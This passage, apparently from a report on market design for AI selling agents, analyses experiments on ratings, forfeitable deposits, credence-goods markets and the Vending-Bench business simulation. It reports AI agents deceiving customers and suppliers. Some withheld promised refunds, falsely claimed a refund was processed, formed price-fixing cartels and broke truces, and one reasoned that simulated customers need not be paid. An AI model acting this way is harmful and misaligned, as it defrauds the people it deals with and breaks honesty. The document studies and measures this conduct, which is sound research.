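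A rating penalty can do little to reduce fabrication in models that seldom fabricate, so Gemini 3.8 Flash would be a better subject for repeating the experiment. Ideally, the repeat would add a fifth version in which the seller gets the note even though its rating hasn't changed. If fabrication fell just as far in that version, the improvement would come from the note's wording, and the rating would only determine when the note is sent.

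## Experiments comparing ratings alone with ratings plus a forfeitable deposit

A warrant is money that a seller stakes on a single claim, such as "new battery", whereas a rating covers the whole sale. If a buyer shows that the claim is false, the buyer takes the money. Otherwise, the seller gets it back. Researchers have compared markets that have only ratings with markets that also have warrants, first with human buyers and then with AI agents as both buyers and sellers.

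### Human buyers and automated sellers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025), Mehta, Nichols and colleagues had 250 people buy from automated sellers over about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. They concluded that staked claims limited deception. Their working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), appears to describe the same experiment. Half the participants shopped in a market with only ratings, and the other half in one where sellers could also back their claims with warrants, which are forfeitable deposits. In each of seven rounds, a buyer saw seven products, all advertised as high quality, and could buy up to three. The buyer then learned the true quality, and software automatically left an honest rating. Sellers with a bad record could switch to a new brand for free.

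The working paper describes these sellers as seven bots that followed fixed rules, although a later paper describes them as language models. One bot always sold good products and one always cheated. Another sold good products until it made a sale, then switched to bad ones. In slides about a 50-person pilot, *Improving the Governance of Digital Platforms with Interactive Marketplace Experiments*, Mehta acknowledges that the cheating was "set up by our choices of producers". The experiment therefore shows how people shop when some claims carry a deposit, but not whether an AI agent lies less when its seller's money is at stake.

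People clearly preferred the products with warrants, as estimates from the working paper show for products with the same rating.

| Product | Units sold per round | Average round of first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings-only market | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| Warrant market, no warrant attached | 0.19 | 6.6 |
| Warrant market, warrant attached | 0.49 | 3.2 |

Warrants helped sellers who used them, but part of that gain came from sellers who didn't. Having a warrant increased sales by 0.31 units, while a one-step increase on the rating scale increased them by 0.16. Because these figures measure different kinds of change, they do little to support the researchers' description of a warrant as nearly twice as valuable as a good reputation.

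The preference for warrants made sense at the prices in the experiment. Ignoring the small fee for a challenge, a warranted product left the buyer 2 points better off whether or not the claim was true, because the deposit compensated the buyer for a false claim. An unwarranted product left the buyer 4 points better off if the claim was true and 4 points worse off if it was false. A buyer would have to be more than 75% sure that the claim was true to expect to do better without the warrant.

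Buyers were still worse off overall in the market with warrants. Warranted products cost 20% more, and buyers had the same budget as in the other market, so total sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers also paid to challenge claims that were true. In their draft, the researchers report that false claims became less common but say this result still needs statistical testing.

### What a warranted lie earns

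In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, again including Mehta, replaced both the bots and the human buyers with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each market had ten sellers and ten buyers and ran for ten rounds. Sellers chose what quality to make, what quality to advertise and whether to attach a warrant. They knew the number of rounds and had instructions to maximize profit.

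The platform fixed prices at $8 for products advertised as high quality and $3 for those advertised as low quality. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and was worth $12 to the buyer, while a low-quality one cost $2 and was worth $4. A warrant on a high-quality claim required an $8 deposit, and a challenge cost the buyer $1.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
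| Low quality, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no warrant | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high, with a warrant, successfully challenged | −$2 | $3 |

Suppose buyers challenge a warranted lie with probability p and always win. The lie earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. That is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

Making a false warranted claim stops being worthwhile once buyers challenge such claims more than a quarter of the time. A buyer who has seen the product and knows the claim is false has good reason to challenge it, because they pay $1 to win $8.

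However, the one-quarter threshold compares one lie with one honest sale, and low-quality products were cheaper to make. Each seller had $18 to spend on production per round, enough for four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones. Four honest sales earn $16. Nine warranted lies earn 54 − 72p dollars, where p is the challenge rate, so lying earns more unless buyers challenge at least about 53% of the time. When sellers can make more goods by lowering quality, keeping them honest therefore takes a larger deposit or more frequent challenges.

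A seller can also avoid risking a deposit by lying without a warrant. Lei and colleagues show that warrants solve this problem if buyers refuse to buy anything advertised as high quality without one. An honest seller then attaches a warrant because it costs nothing when the claim is true, and a liar can't profitably do the same. This also works in the last round, when a bad rating no longer deters lying, because a liar loses the deposit at once. But it depends on buyers refusing offers without warrants, and the AI buyers in the experiment bought everything on offer.

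### Results with AI agents on both sides

Over five runs of each market, warrants coincided with far fewer counterfeit sales, meaning low-quality products sold as high-quality ones.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings plus warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
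| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from about 13% of all sales without warrants to 3% with them. The number of counterfeits varied a good deal between runs (the standard deviation was 21.5 without warrants and 9.4 with them), but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

It is less clear that the deposit caused the fall. Sellers made $84 from the 14 remaining counterfeits, or $6 each, which is what a seller makes from a lie when they forfeit nothing. The buyers' total also includes no challenge winnings or fees. Unless the accounts left challenges out, no seller lost a deposit, and sellers probably told the remaining lies without warrants.

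A penalty can deter lying even if no one pays it, so this alone doesn't count against warrants. But every product sold, with or without a warrant, so an unwarranted lie still earned $6 and remained the most profitable choice. A seller that cared only about profit would have kept lying without a warrant. The payoffs can't explain why these sellers mostly stopped.

The sellers may have expected buyers to avoid unwarranted products, as human buyers did in the earlier experiment. Or the instructions may have made them more honest, since only sellers in the warrant market read a passage about honest and misleading advertising and the penalty for being caught. Wording had large effects on the AI merchants in the complaint-penalty experiment. Warrants can have a similar spillover effect on people. *Truth warrants* (2025), a Boston University dissertation, found in news-sharing experiments that warrants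 made people less inclined to share false stories even when they weren't accountable for accuracy. Researchers could test the wording explanation by giving sellers the same passage with the deposit set at zero.

The experiment also gave ratings little chance to work. Every product sold at a fixed price, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's earnings, and L in the honesty condition was zero. Sellers' instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, but their sales records never showed this. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that ratings would have affected earnings only if buyers had been scarce, and they plan to test that. The results so far compare warrants with ratings that carried no financial penalty, so they don't show how much warrants would add to ratings that carry one.

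Most of the gain to buyers came from sellers making more good products. Having 31.8 fewer counterfeits accounted for about $127 of the $709 total. Sellers spent about 64% of their production budgets in the ratings-only market, compared with 92% in the warrant market. It isn't obvious why, but one possible reason is that a seller resetting its reputation could list nothing for a whole turn.

### Stated plans and actual conduct

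Lei and colleagues interviewed sellers in every round of some ratings-only markets to find out whether they would exploit weaknesses in a rating system. The sellers chose between an exploitative option and a compliant one, and the software didn't store the interviews in the sellers' memory. With ten sellers and ten rounds, each run produced 100 answers to each question.

| Situation in the question | Exploitative option | Share choosing it |
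|---|---|---|
| This is the final round, and the seller's reputation is about to disappear | Sell low quality | 100% |
| The seller has many bad reviews from past fraud | Reset its identity | 63.4% |
| Buyers can't yet see any history | Sell low quality while buyers are "blind" | 43.4% |
| A good reputation is valuable | Cut prices to gain a high rating quickly | 23.2% |
| Feedback arrives late | Act dishonestly before it does | 16.2% |

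These figures are weaker evidence of intent than they look. The final-round question suggested the motive by asking whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize your final profit". The question about identity told all sellers, including those that had always been honest, that they had committed fraud. Cutting prices to win customers is ordinary business, and it was impossible in this market because prices were fixed.

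The sellers' actions were less extreme than their answers. They reset their identities 10.6 times per run, in about a tenth of their turns, although many of them presumably had no bad record to escape. They also knew that round ten was the last. If they had all switched to low quality then, as they said they would, output of low-quality products should have jumped. Instead it peaked at 48 units in the first round and then stayed between 10 and 13 units per round. These figures include products honestly sold as low quality, so sellers may still have lied about more of them towards the end. Their written reasoning did turn to deception more often in rounds eight to ten.

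Even so, lying was common in the markets where the interviews took place, with counterfeits making up 26% of listings, or 131.6 units per run. That is nearly three times the 45.8 in the ratings-only runs that Lei and colleagues compared with runs using warrants, though both sets of markets supposedly had the same rules.

### The price war, and sellers who talk to one another

Lei and colleagues also tested whether warrants still worked when sellers were under financial pressure. They gave sellers a channel for messaging each other and posted one piece of bad news there at the start of each run. The news was either higher platform fees, a price war, or a loan payment due in a week that the seller couldn't cover.

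| News posted to sellers | Counterfeits, ratings only | Counterfeits, ratings plus warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None (the main comparison) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Loan payment due in a week | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated counterfeits in two of the three cases but hardly reduced them in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war makes honesty less attractive by reducing margins, but margins did not shrink in the simulation. Sellers only read that competitors had cut their prices. Actual prices stayed the same, so an honest high-quality sale still earned $4. The explanation could well hold in a real market, where a seller who has to cut an $8 price to $6 earns only $2 on that sale. The price-war result may also be partly chance, since there were only five runs and the standard deviation was almost eight counterfeits.

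With ratings alone, bad news and a chat channel coincided with about 80% fewer counterfeits than in the main comparison, a larger drop than warrants produced on their own. This is puzzling because Lei and colleagues had expected financial pressure to encourage lying.

Talking to other sellers may have made the agents more honest. They could describe their plans before listing anything, and models trained to be helpful may be reluctant to announce a fraud, or may stick to an honest plan once they have stated it. People often keep promises even when nothing forces them to. In theory the messages shouldn't have mattered, because they didn't change anyone's profit.

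The experiment can't test this explanation, because no market had a chat channel without bad news. The paper is also inconsistent about whether sellers in the main comparison could talk to one another. Its main text and a table caption indicate they couldn't, but an appendix states they could. If the appendix is right, either the bad news itself made the difference or something else changed between the sets of runs. Lei and colleagues have designed a follow-up that would help settle the matter by having sellers announce in advance whether they will be honest.

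Three sets of ratings-only markets produced about 132, 46 and 9 counterfeits per run. Because those results vary so much, the fall from 45.8 to 14.0 with a deposit looks less reliable. Other researchers should repeat the experiment, ideally with several newer models and with buyers who can run out of money.

### Which claims a warrant can cover

In both experiments, buyers learned a product's true quality immediately and for free, and the software judged every challenge correctly. Real buyers have to prove their case to someone, and they will do so only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of winning is worth more than the challenge fee plus the time and money needed to prove it.

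Suppose the laptop seller's agent stakes $100 on the claim "new battery", and a challenge costs $5. The laptop's own software reports how many times the battery has been charged, so the buyer can take a screenshot in a minute. With a 90% chance of winning, a challenge is worth about $85 to the buyer. A claim that the laptop has had a necessary $40 motherboard repair is harder to check. The buyer might pay a technician $60 to open the machine, and the technician might still be unable to tell whether the repair had been needed. If the chance of winning is 20%, the buyer loses about $45 on average by challenging, so a dishonest seller could safely stake $100 on the claim. A warrant could make matters worse, because buyers may take the deposit as evidence that the repair was genuine.

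Warrants suit specific facts that a buyer can easily check, such as the amount of memory, the screen size or whether a charger is in the box. A claim like "great for students" is too vague to prove false. Warrants also don't protect a seller whose agent accepts too low a price, because the buyer has no reason to complain.

Arbel and Gilbert (2024) propose a related system in *Truth Bounties*, designed for news and other online statements, that might better protect a rival whose goods the agent has slandered. Anyone, not just a customer, can claim the deposit by presenting evidence to private arbitrators. A rival could then challenge a false claim that its laptop was stolen, but only if the seller had staked money on that claim, and a careful liar would not. Harper and Bambauer (2026) note in *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* that such systems do nothing about false claims with no money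 staked on them, and that staking money on a false claim may make it more convincing until someone challenges it.

Where warrants apply, they give an AI selling agent better feedback than ratings do, because a lost challenge identifies the false claim and a star rating doesn't. The deposit also gives the seller more reason to check the agent's work. In the earlier example, an agent invented a selling point in one listing out of twenty, and ratings alone justified less than a minute of checking per listing. If each invention also carried a $100 deposit, and 60% of buyers won it, the expected loss per invention would rise from $2.80 to $62.80. At $10 an hour, that would justify almost nineteen minutes of checking per listing. But the seller could avoid the expense by telling the agent never to attach warrants, as long as buyers kept buying without them.

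### False challenges and the cost of deposits

A deposit also gives buyers a reason to cheat. Someone who receives exactly what the listing promised could claim otherwise to try to win the deposit, or swap the new battery for an old one before taking the screenshot. Arbel and Gilbert, whose proposal Harper and Bambauer discuss, would charge a fee for each challenge. The fee has to be large enough to deter bad challenges without deterring good ones, so they suggest a single-digit percentage of the deposit, subject to a minimum.

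How well the fee deters false challenges depends on how often the judge makes mistakes. In Lei and colleagues' market, the fee was an eighth of the deposit, so a false challenge would be profitable only if the judge wrongly sided with the buyer more than one time in eight. With a 5% fee, that threshold would drop to one time in twenty. The time it takes to file a complaint also deters people, but much less if an AI buying agent files it for them. Some buyers challenge true claims even when they can't win, as in the experiment with human buyers. The working paper suggests explaining the cost to them more clearly.

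Someone also has to judge disputes. Mehta and colleagues' working paper envisages juries of users, which Meituan, a Chinese food delivery service, and Idle Fish, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, already use for complaints. Some evidence suggests that dispute resolution can withstand manipulation. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and She (2026) simulated a market of self-interested agents and found that mediation kept honest agents better off even when attackers did their best to exploit it. A platform would still have to pay for judging, and for a $15 phone case the cost could easily exceed the sum in dispute.

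Deposits also favor sellers with more cash. Someone who ships ten laptops a week and stakes $100 on each for four weeks has $4,000 tied up at any time. At 10% annual interest, that costs only about 77 cents per laptop, but a seller who can't raise $4,000 can't offer the warrants. In the experiment with human buyers, products without warrants sold about half as well in the market where warrants were available as in the market where they weren't, so a poor but honest seller could be worse off than if warrants didn't exist.

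Lei and colleagues didn't test this burden, because sellers' $18 budgets had to cover production but not deposits. They recognize that including deposits would make warranted goods less profitable, and with their numbers it could reverse the result. One warranted high-quality product would take $12 of the budget, and the remaining $6 would make three low-quality ones, for a total profit of $7. Spending the whole $18 on honestly advertised low-quality products would earn $9. If buyers refused high-quality claims without a warrant, sellers short of cash would earn more by making only low-quality products.

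The case for warrants is that they are optional, honest sellers get their money back, and buyers in the human experiment paid a 20% premium for them. They can also help a newcomer who has some cash but no ratings. One worry is that a rich seller could afford to lose deposits and keep lying. In the slides, Mehta replies that such a seller currently faces no penalty, and that lost challenges would at least limit the seller's reach.

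The agent's developer could also put up the deposit, although neither experiment tried this. A developer has more money than someone selling one old laptop, and a forfeited deposit, unlike a bad rating, would directly cost the developer money whenever its agent made something up. The developer could vouch that the agent added nothing to the seller's notes, which the platform could check by comparing the notes with the listing. It couldn't sensibly vouch for the notes themselves, such as what the seller typed about the battery.

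## Experiment: AI experts whose customers cannot judge the service

Buyers of a credence good, such as a repair, may never learn its true quality, whereas buyers in the warrant experiments learned a product's quality as soon as they bought it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for such services. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, played both the experts and their customers. The experts cheated most of the time, even when customers could recognize them from earlier rounds. They almost stopped cheating when their instructions told them to care about fairness or joint gains.

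### Three ways to cheat

Erlei and Meub took the game from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), an experiment with people. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth $10 to the customer. A big treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while a small one costs $2 and solves only small problems.

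Each expert posts a price for each treatment, and the customers see all the prices before choosing an expert. Experts can diagnose every problem perfectly and at no cost. A customer who stays out of the market gets $1.60.

Suppose an expert charges $3 for the small treatment and $7 for the big one, which is $1 above cost in each case.

| Problem | What the expert does | Customer's gain | Expert's profit |
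|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small treatment for $3 (honest) | $7 | $1 |
| Small | Small treatment for $7 (overcharging) | $3 | $5 |
| Small | Big treatment for $7 (over-treatment) | $3 | $1 |
| Big | Big treatment for $7 (honest) | $3 | $1 |
| Big | Small treatment for $7 (under-treatment) | −$7 | $5 |

Three of these outcomes leave the customer $3 better off. A customer who pays $7 and has a working laptop can't tell an honest big repair from overcharging or over-treatment. Under-treatment is the only kind of cheating customers can detect, because the laptop still doesn't work.

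If every expert gives the small treatment and charges the higher price, a customer's problem gets solved half the time. Buying is then worth $5 minus the price on average, which is better than staying out only if the price is $3 or less. Standard theory predicts that selfish experts will compete by lowering their prices to $3 and will keep cheating. The market then produces a total of $12 a round, compared with $24 if experts treated customers honestly.

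### Rules, instructions and memory

Erlei and Meub ran the market under three sets of rules. In the free market, experts could cheat in all three ways. Under "verifiability", customers could see which treatment they had received, so experts had to charge the price for that treatment and couldn't overcharge. Under "liability", experts had to solve the problem, so they couldn't under-treat customers.

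The experts also differed in their objectives. By default, they had none. Others had instructions to maximize either their own payoff or the two players' combined payoff, and the rest had prompts that read "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B". Except under liability, every prompt also stated that the expert had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem, so even the default prompt implied that leaving a problem unsolved was acceptable. The prompts never mentioned repairs or customers, and an agent that thought it was fixing someone's laptop might have behaved better.

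Erlei and Meub ran a single-round version 50 times per condition. In the free market, customers did not buy unless the experts were maximizing joint gains. Under liability, every customer bought.

The longer version had 16 rounds, with 15 runs per condition, and left out liability. "Reputation" meant only that customers could recognize an expert from earlier rounds, because experts kept fixed labels such as A1 and A2. Without reputation, the software shuffled the labels every round. Customers saw a record of their own purchases and payoffs, but no public ratings or other information about how an expert had treated anyone else.

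### An effect that changed sign

The table shows results from the free market. Incomes are totals for four customers over 16 rounds. Together, the customers would have earned $102 if they had stayed out every round.

| Experts' objective | Customers' income without reputation | Customers' income with reputation | Under-treatment without reputation | Under-treatment with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
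| None (default) | $103 | $184 | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| Own payoff | $160 | $55 | 100% | 100% |
| Fairness | $355 | $283 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Joint gains | $399 | $411 | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Reputation appears to have helped the customers of default experts and badly hurt the customers of self-interested ones. But much of this difference came from the problems customers happened to have. Self-interested experts under-treated every customer with a big problem, so customers got their $10 only when the problem was small. Without reputation, customers bought 66.6% of the time, paid $3.95 on average and earned $2.50 a round, including the $1.60 for rounds they sat out. If s is the share of buyers with small problems, then

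2.50 = 0.666 × (10s − 3.95) + 0.334 × 1.60

which makes s about 69%. With reputation, the same calculation gives about 48%. Both should have been close to 50%, since experts can't influence which problem a customer arrives with. Over some 640 purchases, 69% is too high to be chance if the software drew each problem separately, so perhaps the runs shared some of their draws.

With an even split of problems, customers of self-interested experts would have earned about $79 without reputation and $67 with it, which shrinks the gap from $105 to about $12. For default experts, the same correction reduces the gain from reputation from $81 to roughly $30. Reputation still hurts customers of self-interested experts and helps customers of default experts, but both effects are much smaller than in the published totals.

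The experts' choices are better evidence because they don't depend on this luck. Experts decided in advance how they would treat each of the four customers, including those who then went elsewhere. With reputation, default experts planned to under-treat about 6 percentage points less often and to overcharge about 2 points less often. Self-interested experts planned to overcharge slightly less, but their planned under-treatment did not clearly change.

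Among the purchases customers made from default experts, overcharging rose from 61.5% to 100% when customers could recognize experts. The experts' plans for all four customers show no shift towards the kind of cheating customers can't detect, although the rise among purchases would fit one.

The experts' objective mattered far more than reputation did. Telling experts to care about fairness or joint gains cut under-treatment from nearly every big problem to fewer than one in fifteen. However, the experts told to care about fairness over-treated about a quarter of small problems. At prices of $4 and $8, an honest small treatment gives the expert $2 and the customer $6, while an unnecessary big one gives each $2. An agent that cares only about equality may therefore choose the big treatment, even though it lowers the total gain by $4.

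Experts who maximized joint gains lost about $60 between them because they set prices too low to cover their costs, which helped buyers at the expense of the experts' own sellers. In the free market, a seller would have had good financial reasons to avoid both the joint-gains and fairness objectives. Under verifiability, however, experts earned more in markets of fair experts than in markets of selfish or default ones.

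### Why customers kept buying from cheats

When self-interested experts first posted their prices, almost nobody bought. The experts then cut their prices, and from the fourth round nearly every customer bought. In the version with reputation, customers paid $4.11 on average. At that price, buying from an expert who is certain to cheat is worth about 89 cents, so customers would have done better to take the $1.60 for not buying. Their own records showed their losses next to the expert's label. Erlei and Meub conclude that customers focused on the low prices and ignored the incentives those prices gave experts.

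Experts therefore lost customers because they were expensive, and hardly ever because they cheated. In the honesty condition, L (the profit a seller loses after bad conduct) was close to zero.

Reputation can affect selfish experts even when everyone knows which round is the last, contrary to what Erlei and Meub had expected. Dulleck and colleagues show that customers' memories can keep such experts from under-treating for the first nine rounds. Experts charge $5 for either problem and solve both, and customers stay with those who have treated them well. The price later falls to $3 and under-treatment begins, but customers have no reason to leave, because the other experts are no better by then.

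In the AI version, an expert without customers earns nothing. An expert who charges $5 makes $3 on a small problem and loses $1 on a big one, for an average of $1. An expert who charges $3 and provides only small treatments also makes $1. Under-treating a customer saves $4 once, but if the customer never returns, the expert loses $1 in every later round, so it isn't worthwhile while more than four rounds remain.

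GPT-5.1's customers made no such threat, and the experiment's design made it harder for them to discourage cheating. All four experts in a market used the same model and had the same objective, so a customer who left one cheat usually found another. The experts' records listed their prices, customer numbers and payoffs, but not whether a customer left because of the price or the treatment. The AI merchants in the complaint-penalty experiment also changed little until they received a note explaining what had gone wrong.

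AI agents do punish in simpler games. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other. When the models could see that a new partner had exploited someone in the previous round, they refused to cooperate 80% to 100% of the time. But in the prisoner's dilemma, refusing leaves a player better off whatever the partner does, while punishing a cheat in the repair market can mean giving up the lowest price.

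### People in the same market

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play for real money over 16 rounds. The values were the same as in the AI experiment, except that experts without customers also received $1.60. The table compares their free market with the one that used default AI experts.

| | People, no reputation | People, reputation | AI, no reputation | AI, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
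| Customers who buy | 73% | 85% | 77% | 88% |
| Under-treatment | 73% | 64% | 99.8% | 86.7% |
| Overcharging | 79% | 62% | 61.5% | 100% |
| Average price paid | $5.35 | $5.80 | $4.66 | $4.63 |
| Customers per expert with any | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Human customers weren't especially good at disciplining experts either. More of them bought when they could recognize experts, but the drops in cheating shown here weren't statistically significant. They also chose the expert with the lowest price for the big treatment about two-thirds of the time, and on average they too would have earned more by staying out of the market. So both human and AI buyers chase low prices, though GPT-5.1's customers were much more likely to choose the same cheap expert.

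Human customers did react to bad treatment. In versions where each customer met one expert at a time, they bought 57% of the time after a satisfactory treatment and 32% of the time after an under-treatment. The human experts also varied, and in one version without safeguards, 27% of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. GPT-5.1's experts cheated nearly always or hardly ever, depending on their instructions.

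Liability had a far larger effect on people than reputation did. In the competitive market, it raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved, from 13% to 92%. When the market also had reputation, liability raised efficiency from 14% to 96%. Experts still overcharged about two-thirds of the time, but overcharging only moves money from the customer to the expert, whereas under-treatment costs $2 without solving the customer's problem.

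The AI customers' willingness to buy under liability supports the same conclusion, though only in single-round markets. Enforcing liability outside a laboratory requires proof that the problem remains. This is easy to prove for a laptop that won't start but, as Dulleck and colleagues point out, much harder for a patient who is still in pain.

### Public records and visible instructions

The AI customers knew only their own history, but adding public ratings might not prevent under-treatment if experts can set their own prices. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) tested public records with people in the same game. When prices were fixed, customers went back less often to experts who had under-treated them. When experts set their own prices, those who had under-treated customers cut their prices in later rounds, and under-treatment was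 more common overall.

When experts competed on price, they overcharged significantly more if everyone could see every customer's history than if histories were private, and under-treatment was no lower. Mimra and colleagues suggest that public information about bad treatment made experts compete harder on price, which left them less to gain from treating customers well.

AI agents may also make poor use of public records. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues studied, models that kept the same partner achieved 59% of the gains from full cooperation. When partners changed every round and the models could see each new partner's recent history, they achieved 32%. When they could also see the histories of that partner's past partners, they achieved 23%.

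These games had no star ratings, however. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shoppers favored higher ratings, but how strongly they did so differed sharply between models. Buyers using a mix of models could therefore punish bad sellers more or less than GPT-5.1's customers did.

A developer could also supply the missing threat by giving a buying agent an explicit rule, such as never returning to an expert who left a problem unsolved. The rule needs no public rating, because the customer knows whether the problem was solved. However, it would not deter overcharging. The game also assumes that every diagnosis is perfect, and without that assumption the rule would sometimes punish an expert for an honest misdiagnosis.

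Another possibility is to let customers see the objective of the expert's agent. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used the single-round game with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When AI agents played both sides without liability, no customer bought. Erlei then had human customers face human experts who could delegate their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. Many chose joint gains. When customers could see the objective, the experts who did so took business from both selfish AI agents and human experts, and the market became more efficient than one with only people. That advantage disappeared when the objective was hidden.

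If customers can see the objective a seller gives its agent, the seller has a reason to choose an honest one before the first sale, even if customers could never detect cheating afterwards. This works only if the agent follows the displayed instruction. In the experiment, Erlei controlled both the displayed instruction and the one the agent followed. A marketplace that runs the selling agent could also check that the two match, but with an outside agent it would have to rely on the seller's word or the developer's.

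## Business simulations and real trades run by AI agents

Most of the simulated markets described so far lasted fewer than twenty rounds. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has them run a vending machine business for a simulated year and reports how they treat customers, suppliers and rivals. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has let agents trade real goods on behalf of its staff. None of these agents had a rating to protect, so their conduct shows what ratings would have had to correct, and whether the people able to leave a rating would have noticed anything wrong.

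### A year with one vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version of the test. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine's location. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year, and the agent's score is its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and unhappy customers can write in at any time to demand refunds (Andon Labs, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

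Paying a refund lowers the agent's score by the amount paid. Refusing one might lower it too, if unhappy customers bought less afterwards. In the original version they can't. The software gives each product a reference price, a base level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how much demand falls as the price rises. It then calculates roughly

daily sales = base sales × price effect × season and weekday × weather × product variety

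and adds some random variation. Suppose a soda sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans before the other adjustments. Refusing a refund changes nothing in the formula.

Andon Labs says sales in Vending-Bench 2 depend on factors such as weekday, season, weather and price. Its accounts of the test suggest that complaints don't affect sales. Customers in the Arena "almost always pick the cheapest options", and one model concluded that ignoring refund requests carried no clear penalty.

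So L in the honesty condition, the profit a seller loses after bad conduct, appears to be zero, and an agent that refuses a $3.50 refund ends up $3.50 richer. The owner of a real machine might lose regular customers. If someone who brings in $1.50 of profit a week stops buying with 38 weeks of the year left, the owner loses $57. Vending-Bench tests how agents behave when bad service costs them nothing, so it can't show whether a reputation would have restrained them.

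Andon's emphasis on money is common among tests of AI shopkeepers. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, notes that these tests judge a business mainly by its cumulative financial results.

### From Opus 4.6 to the autumn models

Conduct varied a good deal between models released only months apart, as Andon's posts and press accounts of them show.

| Model and month in 2026 | Final balance when running alone | Conduct |
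|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | $8,018 | Withheld promised refunds, lied to suppliers, organized a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Less than Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier models; no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Less than Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5, July | $11,182 | Ignored refund requests, lied to suppliers, joined cartels and broke truces |
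| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $9,619 | Paid refunds, but proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| GPT-6 Astra, by September | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; no collusion |
| Grok 4.7, September | $10,537 | Refused most refunds, lied to suppliers and rivals; no collusion |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | $9,235 | Refused refunds, lied to suppliers; rejected collusion |

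Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then decided to keep the money, the business magazine Inc. reported. It also told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In its end-of-year review, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World. The model also got a 40% discount from one supplier by falsely claiming to buy only from that supplier.

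Opus 4.8 was more honest but worse at business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". When it turned down an unethical plan, its reasoning was usually about getting caught. It called one price-fixing scheme "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent restrained by fear of penalties might respond well to ratings, at least if it can see how a complaint would hurt its sales, which the older merchants in the complaint-penalty experiment didn't work out for themselves.

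Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In separate internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

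Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 running alone, not in these competitive games as TechRepublic reports. In the Arena, it came second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. If Sol's $655 also covers six games, it paid about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 would have given up roughly the same amount by treating customers as Sol did, so refusing refunds earned it very little.

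Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, the third model in those games. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of Sol acting in bad faith too. When all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14.

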